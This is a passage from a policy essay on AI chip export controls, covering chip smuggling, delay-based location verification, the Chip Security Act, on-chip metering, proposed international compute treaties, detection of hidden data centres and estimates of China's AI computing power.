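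Prison has limits as a deterrent too. The maximum sentence is fixed, while profits grow with the number of chips. With a 10% chance of a five-year sentence, a smuggler faces an average of six months in prison. Someone expecting to make $10 million would accept that risk unless they valued a year of freedom at more than $20 million. An employee on an ordinary salary has much less to gain, so is easier to deter. Prison also deters only people the United States can arrest, and Chang has avoided arrest since March. Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence.

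Blacklisting works best against established companies that want to keep buying American chips. A cloud company with billions of dollars of Nvidia equipment has much to lose, whereas the owners of a shell company can register another one.

Catching a larger share of illegal sales would therefore probably do more than raising the maximum penalties. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, proposes that the government certify chip distributors, require exporters to use approved shipping companies and replace paper shipping documents with digital ones. These measures would cover the journey to the first buyer. In the Super Micro case, however, the servers allegedly left for China after the first buyer received them, so investigators would also need a way to check where chips are after delivery.

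## Verifying where chips are and what they do

Officials can check on a delivered chip by asking its owner, visiting the site, or timing how quickly the chip responds to a message. Lawmakers and chip companies have argued most about timing, known as delay-based location verification, because it can cover thousands of chips without site visits.

### Working out a location from a delay

GPS is a poor tool for this job. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that its signals are too weak to pass through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. A delay check uses the data centre's internet connection instead:

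1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer stored in it, and returns the result.
3. The server checks the signature, which confirms that the reply came from that particular chip. The number is new each time, so an old reply won't pass.
4. The server calculates how far away the chip could be, given the time the reply took.

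No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond (ms). The signal has to go out and come back, so:

maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in ms ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and receives a reply 10 ms later. The signal spent at most 5 ms travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,500 km, the farthest light can travel in that time. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, and the mainland is farther, so the chip can't be in either.

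The chip is probably much closer than 1,500 km, because light travels through optical fibre at only about 200 km a millisecond, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign. Officials should still use the larger figure, because it is the only one that is valid regardless of the owner's equipment.

The check works less well near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply from the chip within about 0.9 ms to rule China out, and ordinary network delays can easily exceed that. Officials would need a landmark server inside or next to the data centre.

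A fast reply proves that a chip is near the server, but a slow reply can come from a chip at any distance. If the server is in Singapore, a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, needs at least 25 ms to answer, and its owner can't shorten that time. A chip in Singapore can also take 25 ms if the network is busy or its owner delays the reply. Dorsey's commentary *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) points out that interference can therefore only enlarge the area where the chip might be.

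Officials therefore can't use delay to show that a chip is in China. They have to require the owner to show that the chip is near an approved site, and treat repeated failure as a reason to investigate.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, estimated that a software-only version of the method would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer gives a higher figure for worldwide coverage of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. The top of that range is about 5% of the export bureau's 2026 budget. A test on H100s used rented Google servers, so a working system might not need new ones.

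### Delay checks, inspections and declarations

A delay check works only if the chip is switched on and connected. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that the check reveals little while chips are being shipped or stored in a warehouse. The check also can't cover a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet for security. Other methods can cover these cases, but they cost more or give less certain results.

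| Method | Cost | Intrusiveness | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | Low | Low: gives a rough area and doesn't expose the customer's data | Chips in transit, in storage or offline |
| On-site inspection | High: staff have to travel, and the host country has to agree | High: outsiders enter the building | Whatever happens between visits |
| Live video tour | Moderate | Moderate | Staged or computer-generated scenes |
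| Owner's declaration | Very low | Very low | Any lie that nobody checks |

Nvidia already asks buyers of its high-end servers to provide declarations and allow inspections, but GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that the checks are often done by local salespeople, who benefit from further sales.

Inspections also work badly if the owner knows when to expect them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that visits have to be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are, because otherwise the owner has time to move incriminating objects. A company that keeps its chips in China for 300 days of the year could pass a scheduled audit by bringing them back in time, but an unannounced visit on a random day would have an 82% chance of finding them gone. The United States would have to negotiate standing permission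 from host governments before it could make unannounced visits abroad.

Inspectors can check a site by testing a random sample of its chips. Suppose a site should hold 1,000 chips and 50 are missing. If inspectors pick 60 serial numbers at random from the delivery records, they have a better than 95% chance of choosing at least one missing chip. They can then have each selected chip sign a new random number, which replicas like those in the Super Micro case couldn't do.

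IAPS suggests running delay checks continuously and following up with a video call or visit when a chip fails one. That seems the best use of a small inspection staff, because most honest operators would pass the automatic check and inspectors could concentrate on the rest.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks compulsory for exported AI chips. The bill required chipmakers to build in technology that verifies location, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. It calls for a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The Commerce Department may choose among software, hardware and physical measures, including "periodic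 on-site audits", so it could satisfy the law without any delay checks.

Rehman compares the deadlines in the two versions:

| Requirement | May 2025 bill | March 2026 House committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| Companies must report possible diversion or tampering | 180 days | One year |
| Commerce must assess stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
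| Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them within two years of the assessment |

If the president signed the March version in December 2026, the first mechanisms could arrive as late as December 2027 and the stronger ones as late as December 2030, though Commerce could act sooner. Software checks probably don't need a year. According to Transformer, IAPS has suggested they could take as little as six months, partly because current chips already contain the necessary keys.

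The reporting duty suits the way delay checks work. If a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, companies would have to tell the export bureau after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. An owner couldn't satisfy the rule by blaming a slow network indefinitely.

The committee's version covers chip exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it would do little about chips already smuggled into China. It lets Commerce keep a record of every exported chip's location and user but doesn't require one. Without a full record, inspectors would have no reliable list to sample from.

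The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 supported exploring location verification, but in November 2026 the administration had not endorsed the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The Act was by then in the Senate's defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to include it in the final bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act. Her sources said the measures had changed little, though the unpublished final text could still set different deadlines.

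### Whether the technology is ready

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, has opposed the Act since 2025. That July, it joined other trade groups in asking Congress for a full feasibility study before any legislation. In March 2026 it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who co-sponsored the Act, told MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026 that Nvidia had said something different to him, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He said the company's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

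Nvidia's products support Foster's claim, which would be weak evidence on its own because he wants the bill to pass. In December 2025 the company confirmed that it had built optional software that can identify the country a chip is in. Fudzilla's *Nvidia cooks up chip-tracking tech* (2025) reports that the software measures the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's own servers, the method IAPS had studied. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

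On 30 November 2026, the day before Jensen Huang answered questions from three House committees, Nvidia said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use software called Fleet Intelligence so that US export officials could audit their chips. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) reports that the software already covered more than 100,000 chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia also promised to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

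Location checks now seem feasible, but the objection that they are untested is still partly right. Most of those 100,000 chips presumably belong to customers who chose to install the software and had no reason to fake their location. Nobody has published a large trial in which some owners tried to hide where their chips were, which is a reason to run one during the year before the Act's first deadline. The objection doesn't apply to on-site audits, which the Act also allows.

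Nvidia's programme doesn't make the Act unnecessary. Nvidia would be checking its own customers while profiting from each sale, and it could relax the requirement once Congress lost interest. The announcement also mentions only cloud companies, not buyers that claim to want the servers for their own use, as the buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly did.

Location checks can reveal that a chip is missing but can't recover or disable it. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to have a licence to operate and to verify the licence before connecting.

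### Measuring or limiting a chip's work

A chip can be in the right building and still be training a model for the wrong customer. Several proposals would therefore have the data centre, or the chip itself, report what the chip is doing. Ansari's 2026 taxonomy rates 20 such mechanisms on a four-point scale:

- *Currently deployable* mechanisms exist as products or working prototypes.
- *Near-term* mechanisms need engineering work but no basic research.
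- Mechanisms that *require R&D* are plausible, but nobody has built a working prototype.
- *Speculative* mechanisms are concepts with no clear way to build them.

| Mechanism | What officials could learn | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Currently deployable |
| Power measurement | Whether a site runs large, steady workloads, which may or may not be AI | Currently deployable for rough detection |
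| Workload classification | Whether a job is probably AI training, judging by its use of power, memory and network | Currently deployable with a cooperative operator; near-term with one that may be hiding something |
| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip has performed | Requires R&D |

Workload classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests, but most of their alarms would be false if undeclared training runs were rare. Suppose a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs and 20 of them are undeclared training runs. A classifier that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job would flag 19 of the 20, but also 49 of the other 980 jobs. Fewer than a third of its alarms would be correct, which is enough to help decide which customers to question but not to justify punishing them.

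On-chip metering, which counts operations inside the hardware, would give a firmer answer and could also enforce a limit. In a design by James Petrie, a specialist in hardware security, each chip has an allowance of operations and stops when it runs out, unless the licensing authority has renewed it. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed would use up an allowance of 10²¹ operations in about 29 days. If 1,000 chips each had that allowance, together they could perform at most 10²⁴ operations before the owner had to ask for more.

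The extra circuits would take up little space. Petrie proposes up to 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. That comes to at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Because the blocks are spread across the chip, disabling one achieves little, but they also lack a shared protective enclosure.

Another design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, where it monitors all instructions and data going in and out. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but Ansari points out that nobody has published how much this monitoring would slow the chip down.

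The cheapest option is to adapt the H100's existing counters for operations, memory use and power. Nvidia built them to help programmers find faults, not to stop an owner from falsifying their readings. Ansari would use them in the near term for domestic regulation, where operators mostly cooperate, and reserve sealed processors for cases that need more assurance.

Built-in limits on a chip's use and cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model are among the least mature mechanisms in the taxonomy. Foster's plan for operating licences therefore depends on much less mature technology than the Chip Security Act does. But *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, concludes that governments could verify some international agreements with existing hardware.

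A skilled owner with physical access to a chip may be able to defeat any of these mechanisms. Ansari therefore recommends designs that leave evidence of tampering for inspectors to find, rather than trying to build hardware that nobody can break.

### The dispute over back doors

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with its H20 chip. The regulator claimed that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia replied the following week, in English and Chinese, that its chips had no back doors (hidden means of access) or kill switches (remote off-switches). It also urged US policymakers not to require them, calling the idea a "gift" to hackers (Taipei Times, 2025).

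The regulator published no technical evidence of a back door in the H20. It also had a commercial reason to raise the alarm, since Beijing wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. But it could point to proposals from American politicians. Before the Chip Security Act was introduced, Reuters had reported that Foster wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

The Act doesn't require an off-switch. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the 2025 draft prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. A delay check only needs the chip to sign a number, whereas an off-switch must let someone outside stop the chip. Opponents of the Act often treat the two as the same. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares the Act to the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the Clinton administration promoted in the 1990s. A researcher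 found a serious flaw in the Clipper chip in 1994, and only one commercial phone used it. The comparison is a fair warning about operating licences, but it fits delay checks poorly because they give nobody access to the customer's data.

A Chinese buyer still has no easy way to confirm that nothing besides the location check was added to a chip. Nvidia writes the software and keeps much of it secret, and a later update could add functions the buyer never agreed to. Promises from Nvidia or the US government can't reassure the buyer, who distrusts both.

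Aarne and Petrie describe ways to build a guarantee processor that rival governments could check for themselves. The simplest is to publish the design and let experts from every country review it. Governments might still fear a flaw too subtle to find, so engineers from both sides could design the processor together and justify each choice as they went.

If the two sides can't work together even to that extent, each could build its own processor to the same specification, and the device would carry both. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A back door in the American processor would then be useless unless the Chinese one had the same back door. Aarne and Petrie suggest that doubling the hardware might raise the added cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors,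 perhaps by putting one side's enclosure inside the other's.

A sound design doesn't guarantee that a factory follows it, so inspectors would also take finished devices at random and examine them in detail. If they test a share *p* of all devices and a factory has altered *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If inspectors randomly test one device in 1,000, their chance of finding at least one altered device is 63% when there are 1,000 of them, 95% when there are 3,000, and only 1% when there are ten. Random testing would therefore protect well against secret training on thousands of altered chips but do little to stop the theft of a finished model, for which Aarne and Petrie think a single compromised device might be enough.

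## Finding and stopping unauthorised projects

In early December 2026, no government required a general licence to train a large AI model, and no treaty limited training. The European Union and California make developers report on their largest models, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, but it doesn't approve training runs in advance. China makes companies register chatbots and similar services before opening them to the public, but this requirement applies to the service rather than the training. The United States and China agreed in 2026 to hold talks on AI, but they did not agree to cap it.

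Very few AI projects are unauthorised today, apart from those that use chips obtained in breach of export controls. The methods below are mostly proposals for enforcing a limit that governments might agree on later. Such a limit would be harder to police than an export ban, because inspectors would have to find undeclared chips.

Under most proposals, governments would register their AI chips, gather them in declared sites, inspect those sites, search for undeclared ones and respond to violations, in that order. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight such proposals and found that they focus more on monitoring declared sites than on finding hidden ones.

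### Registering chips and gathering them together

Under a chip registry, owners tell a regulator how many AI chips they have, what type they are and where they are kept, and update the entry whenever they sell one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could set up a registry in less than a year. They assume political determination like that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of their estimates.

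They prefer to track chips rather than data centres because the world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of them without AI chips, but fewer than 20 factories that make the chips. Supply-chain records can expose a false declaration. If manufacturers' records show that 50,000 chips went to a country and chip owners there declare 45,000, inspectors know that 5,000 are missing, though not where they are.

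This works well for new chips, but nobody kept a central record of those already sold. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but had located the buildings that house only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite these figures, expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

The next step is to move the chips into fewer places. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out the strictest version. Each country would have 120 days to put every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Large data centres could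 stay where they are, and owners of smaller clusters would keep their chips but use them over a network.

Fewer sites are easier to inspect. They are also easier to shut down if a country breaks the agreement, which Scher and colleagues count as an advantage. Some governments will see this as a reason to refuse, because they would be showing a rival where to strike.

### Inspecting declared sites

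At a declared site, inspectors count the chips, check serial numbers against the registry and install cameras that show whether anyone adds or removes hardware. They can also watch the exits, as American and Soviet inspectors did at each other's missile factories under a 1987 treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds checks for hidden rooms that could hold a second cluster.

Electricity use offers another check. If a site declares 10,000 H100s, which need about 14 megawatts (MW), but draws 20 MW, the operator has to explain the difference. Scher and Thiergart warn that the check works badly when a building mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary processors.

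Inspectors also have to know what the declared chips are doing. Until secure on-chip checks are ready, Scher and Thiergart suggest two other methods.

One way to prevent unauthorised training is to limit the connections between chips. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within each group of 128 chips but only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still run a finished model but could not efficiently join a large training run. This needs only minor changes to existing equipment, though it will become less reliable if developers learn to train with less communication.

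The other method is to repeat part of a declared training run. The operator records the training data and settings and saves copies of the model's weights at intervals. Inspectors pick a random stretch between two saved copies, run it again from the first, and check that it produces the second. This takes far less computing power than the original run. But inspectors need a data centre that both governments trust with the developer's secrets, and Scher and Thiergart think building one could take up to six years.

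### Searching for undeclared sites

A government that wants to cheat will keep some chips off the registry. Each search method can detect something different:

| Method | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, including infrared | Construction, large cooling equipment and steady heat | Can't show whether the computers are for AI |
| Energy data | Large loads that run day and night | Many factories and cryptocurrency mines look similar |
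| Supplier and financial records | Purchases of chips, cooling equipment and other specialised parts | May identify a buyer without identifying a building |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Projects of any size, including research that needs few chips | Depends on people who may fear punishment |
| Challenge inspections | Whether a suspected building contains AI chips | Inspectors need a lead and permission to enter |

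Satellites are the only one of these tools that a country can use without help from inside the other country. Getting detailed energy data usually requires the electricity company's cooperation, although spies may obtain some of it.

Whistleblowers are more likely to expose large projects than small ones. Suppose each employee of a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 87% with 200 employees and 10% with ten. The true figures would depend heavily on the country, since an employee in a police state risks far more by speaking to inspectors.

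Investigators can also track where AI specialists work. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. If several of them left their jobs for an unknown employer, investigators would have a reason to ask why.

### How small a site inspectors can find

An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or nearly 1.3 kW per chip. Cooling and other equipment bring the total to about 1.4 kW per chip. The table shows how a site's power use and appearance change with its size, and how long it would take to train a model if each chip ran at 40% of its 16-bit maximum speed, as assumed earlier.

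| H100s | Power | Outward signs | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | A very large industrial site | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | Cooling plant unusually large for the building | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 140 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10 months | 80 years |

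Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites with around 10,000 H100s or more, if the owner isn't trying to hide them. They rely on a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every test site above 10 MW and missed all four below. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may well do better. But detection is harder when the owner conceals a site, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

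The number of buildings to check also rises sharply below that size. By one estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres use more than 10 MW, while 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 100 kW. Including every other building that draws 100 kW brings the number to check into the millions.

A treaty's threshold therefore has to match what its inspectors can find. If they can reliably find sites with 10,000 or more H100s, they can probably enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP against any single hidden site, because a smaller site would need more than ten months to reach it. A limit of 10²⁴ would be too low to enforce this way, since a hidden site with 1,000 H100s would pass it within a month.

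Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. They would also ban clusters that can perform more than 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 10,000 or 100,000 H100s at full speed. Satellites have a good chance of finding sites of that size. These limits are easier to enforce, but they would let developers legally train models with a thousand times as much compute as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft allows.

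A violator could also spread one training run over several sites. Google has already trained its Gemini models across multiple data centres. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a state could divide 100,000 chips among 20 sites, and that even a 30% increase in cost would not deter it. Inspectors would then have to look for sites of 5,000 chips, which are too small for satellites to detect reliably.

The problem also gets worse with time. Scher and Thiergart estimate that training becomes about three times as efficient each year, and the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. Together, these gains cut the power needed for a given ability by a factor of 4.8 a year. If both trends continued and a violator could get the newest chips, a project that needs 14 MW today would need about 140 kW in three years.

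If governments track every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock can't grow, and it will shrink over time because AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think the search for hidden chips matters most when an agreement begins. They also expect chip production to remain concentrated enough to monitor for some years, because a secret factory for advanced chips would be much harder to build and hide than a secret data centre.

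### The draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The halt it proposes could last for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will to agree to it.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would make its main decisions by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would run the registry and the inspections. The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It also bans further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP, because many powerful models are already available to download and can't be recalled.

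Before a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only training methods from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 H100s to fit these thresholds. Using 8-bit numbers and running at half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone who stayed under the limit could therefore easily exceed the monitoring threshold but would struggle to exceed the threshold for the ban.

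Only countries in the agreement could normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them, which would give other countries a reason to join. A chip factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan would need a special arrangement because of its disputed status, and Scher and colleagues point out that it already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

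Satellites cannot find clusters anywhere near as small as the 16-chip limit. Scher and colleagues concede that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to locate, so enforcement at that level would depend on sales records, police powers and informants. That could work in a country whose government wants to comply, but it offers little protection if the government itself is hiding the chips, and a treaty between rivals has to cover that case.

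Under the draft, the Executive Council approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site. If the consensus rule applies to these approvals, either the United States or China could block a visit to its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspired this part of the draft, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes against it. Even so, no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

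### Who would do the inspecting

Several researchers would give this work to an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes building one gradually. Government AI safety institutes would first test models together, then agree on common safeguards and monitor compliance, and finally try out audits and inspections of data centres.

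Belfield proposes supporting this agency with a separate agreement under which only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips. He argues that this approach suits chips better than nuclear technology. Each of the dual-use nuclear goods that exporting countries control has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

The threat of a chip import ban gives Brazil or Indonesia a strong reason to accept inspectors. It gives the United States almost none, since American companies design most of the chips, and it gives China less reason as Chinese chip factories improve. The United States and China would have to accept inspection mainly because each wanted to inspect the other.

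Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to look for violations too and pass what they find to the agency's inspectors, as they do with nuclear weapons programmes. This would give the inspectors far better information than they could collect alone. But a government might withhold evidence to protect its sources, or exaggerate it to get inspectors into a rival's buildings.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) recommends separating the jobs of writing the rules, enforcing them and checking whether enforcement worked. It compares the checking to a tax audit. An agency that both licensed training runs and judged its own record would have a reason to overlook its mistakes.

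### Responding to a violation

If inspectors find a prohibited project, governments could cut off the host country's supply of chips, impose sanctions, sabotage the project or attack it. Under the draft treaty, members would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" development.

The milder responses are slow. A country that loses its chip supply can keep using the chips it has for years, and sanctions usually take months or longer to do serious damage. A government that expelled inspectors from a declared site with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days and one of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. The threat of sanctions might still deter a government from starting a run, but sanctions would be too slow to stop one already under way.

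Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips and dismantling the supply chain as a more drastic safeguard. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving other countries plenty of time to act. They rejected the idea because people would also lose the benefits of running existing models. The draft instead relies on monitoring and on members being willing to shut down a site quickly.

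### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. If one state tried to gain dominance through superintelligent AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because each state expects this, none would try. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

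The responses would escalate from spying to covert interference with a training run, then to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that something like this arrangement already exists, because large data centres are vulnerable and a state that feared permanent defeat would act to prevent it. They want governments to make the arrangement more stable by telling each other how they would respond, building data centres away from cities and allowing some inspection.

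Critics, including Jason Ross Arnold in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubt that states can see each other's progress well enough for deterrence by sabotage to work. Suppose an intelligence agency examines 1,000 large data centres, two of which contain a dangerous project, and judges each site correctly 99% of the time. It will probably identify both, but it will also wrongly flag about ten harmless sites. Inspectors could visit all 12 and rule out the harmless ones, whereas a state that relies on sabotage would attack five harmless sites for every dangerous one. More inspection would reduce the errors, but it requires cooperation, which this kind of deterrence was supposed to make unnecessary.

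It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. A treaty can ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, but a "bid for dominance" has no agreed measure, and an ordinary commercial model may look like part of one. David Abecassis, who later co-wrote the draft treaty, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs clearer limits, set early enough for states to act in time. Uncertainty can itself deter, because a state that doesn't know where the limit is will stay well back from it, but this argument is less convincing for AI than for a military invasion. Staying far from an unknown limit on AI would require a country's companies to give up much of their ordinary work, whereas a country gives up little by not invading its neighbour.

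The most serious danger of deterrence by sabotage is escalation. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation, so each side can stay safe by doing nothing, whereas deterrence by sabotage may require a state to attack first, and again each time its rival rebuilds. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, did not start a war, and defenders of sabotage can cite it as a precedent. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and it later expanded its nuclear programme. An attack on a Chinese or American data centre would hit a nuclear power, which might mistake it for the start of a wider attack.

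A treaty gives its members an agreed limit, and a chance to inspect a site and hear the other side's explanation before they decide whether to use force. They might still use it in the end, so a treaty doesn't remove the danger.

### Watching researchers

The draft treaty's limits on research cover more efficient training, training across scattered sites and the design of better AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from carrying out, funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited parts of this research. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists who used to work in these fields or now work in related ones, and could place auditors in some organisations.

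Critics object that this would put many people under surveillance for lawful work. It would also raise constitutional questions in the United States. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the state can treat privately developed knowledge as secret.

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that the limits on chips would otherwise fail. The arithmetic above supports them, because if the power a project needs falls from 14 MW to 140 kW in three years, inspectors lose their best means of finding it. Governments might then have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider worse than restricting research. They also argue that a private race to superintelligence could leave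 perhaps one to ten people in control of it, and that this would threaten freedom more than inspections would. That argument will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is likely and fairly close.

They would exempt research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or robotics. The boundary would be hard to maintain, because a cheaper way to train a medical model might also work for general-purpose models. In an emergency, the director-general could move the boundary immediately, and the change could last up to 30 days without the Executive Council's approval.

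The protections for researchers can make the interviews less useful. The draft allows a scientist's own government to oversee an interview, in case foreign officials abuse their position. If that government is running a secret project, the scientist would have to reveal it in front of the officials with the most reason to punish them.

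## Judging whether the controls slow AI development

Nobody can observe what China would have built without the controls. Comparing China before and after October 2022 doesn't isolate their effect, because ChatGPT appeared the following month and set off a worldwide rush for AI chips. Beijing was also already subsidising its own chip industry, and developers everywhere kept finding cheaper ways to train models.

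Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures: how much computing power China has, how many AI chips it makes, how far its best models trail American ones, and what its developers say is holding them back.

### China's computing power

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% was in China, including Chinese-made chips.

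Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives a lower estimate of Chinese companies' share of the world's AI chips, at just over 5% at the end of 2025. That is less than the share of any one of the largest American cloud companies, but it excludes smuggled chips. The world total was then about 20 million H100 equivalents, so 5% is about a million. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips brings China's total to about 1.7 million, or 8%.

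Those figures don't cover chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes a count of 2.7 million that includes chips rented from Western cloud companies. A second ChinaTalk writer, who had not seen that number, added up what Chinese AI services would need and got 2.8 million, but conceded that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

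The amount of compute that Chinese companies rent is especially uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were available to rent commercially, but this is only an upper limit on how much Chinese companies rent. Foreign data centres matter more because Beijing has told technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The November 2026 US rule now restricts their access to that hardware abroad.

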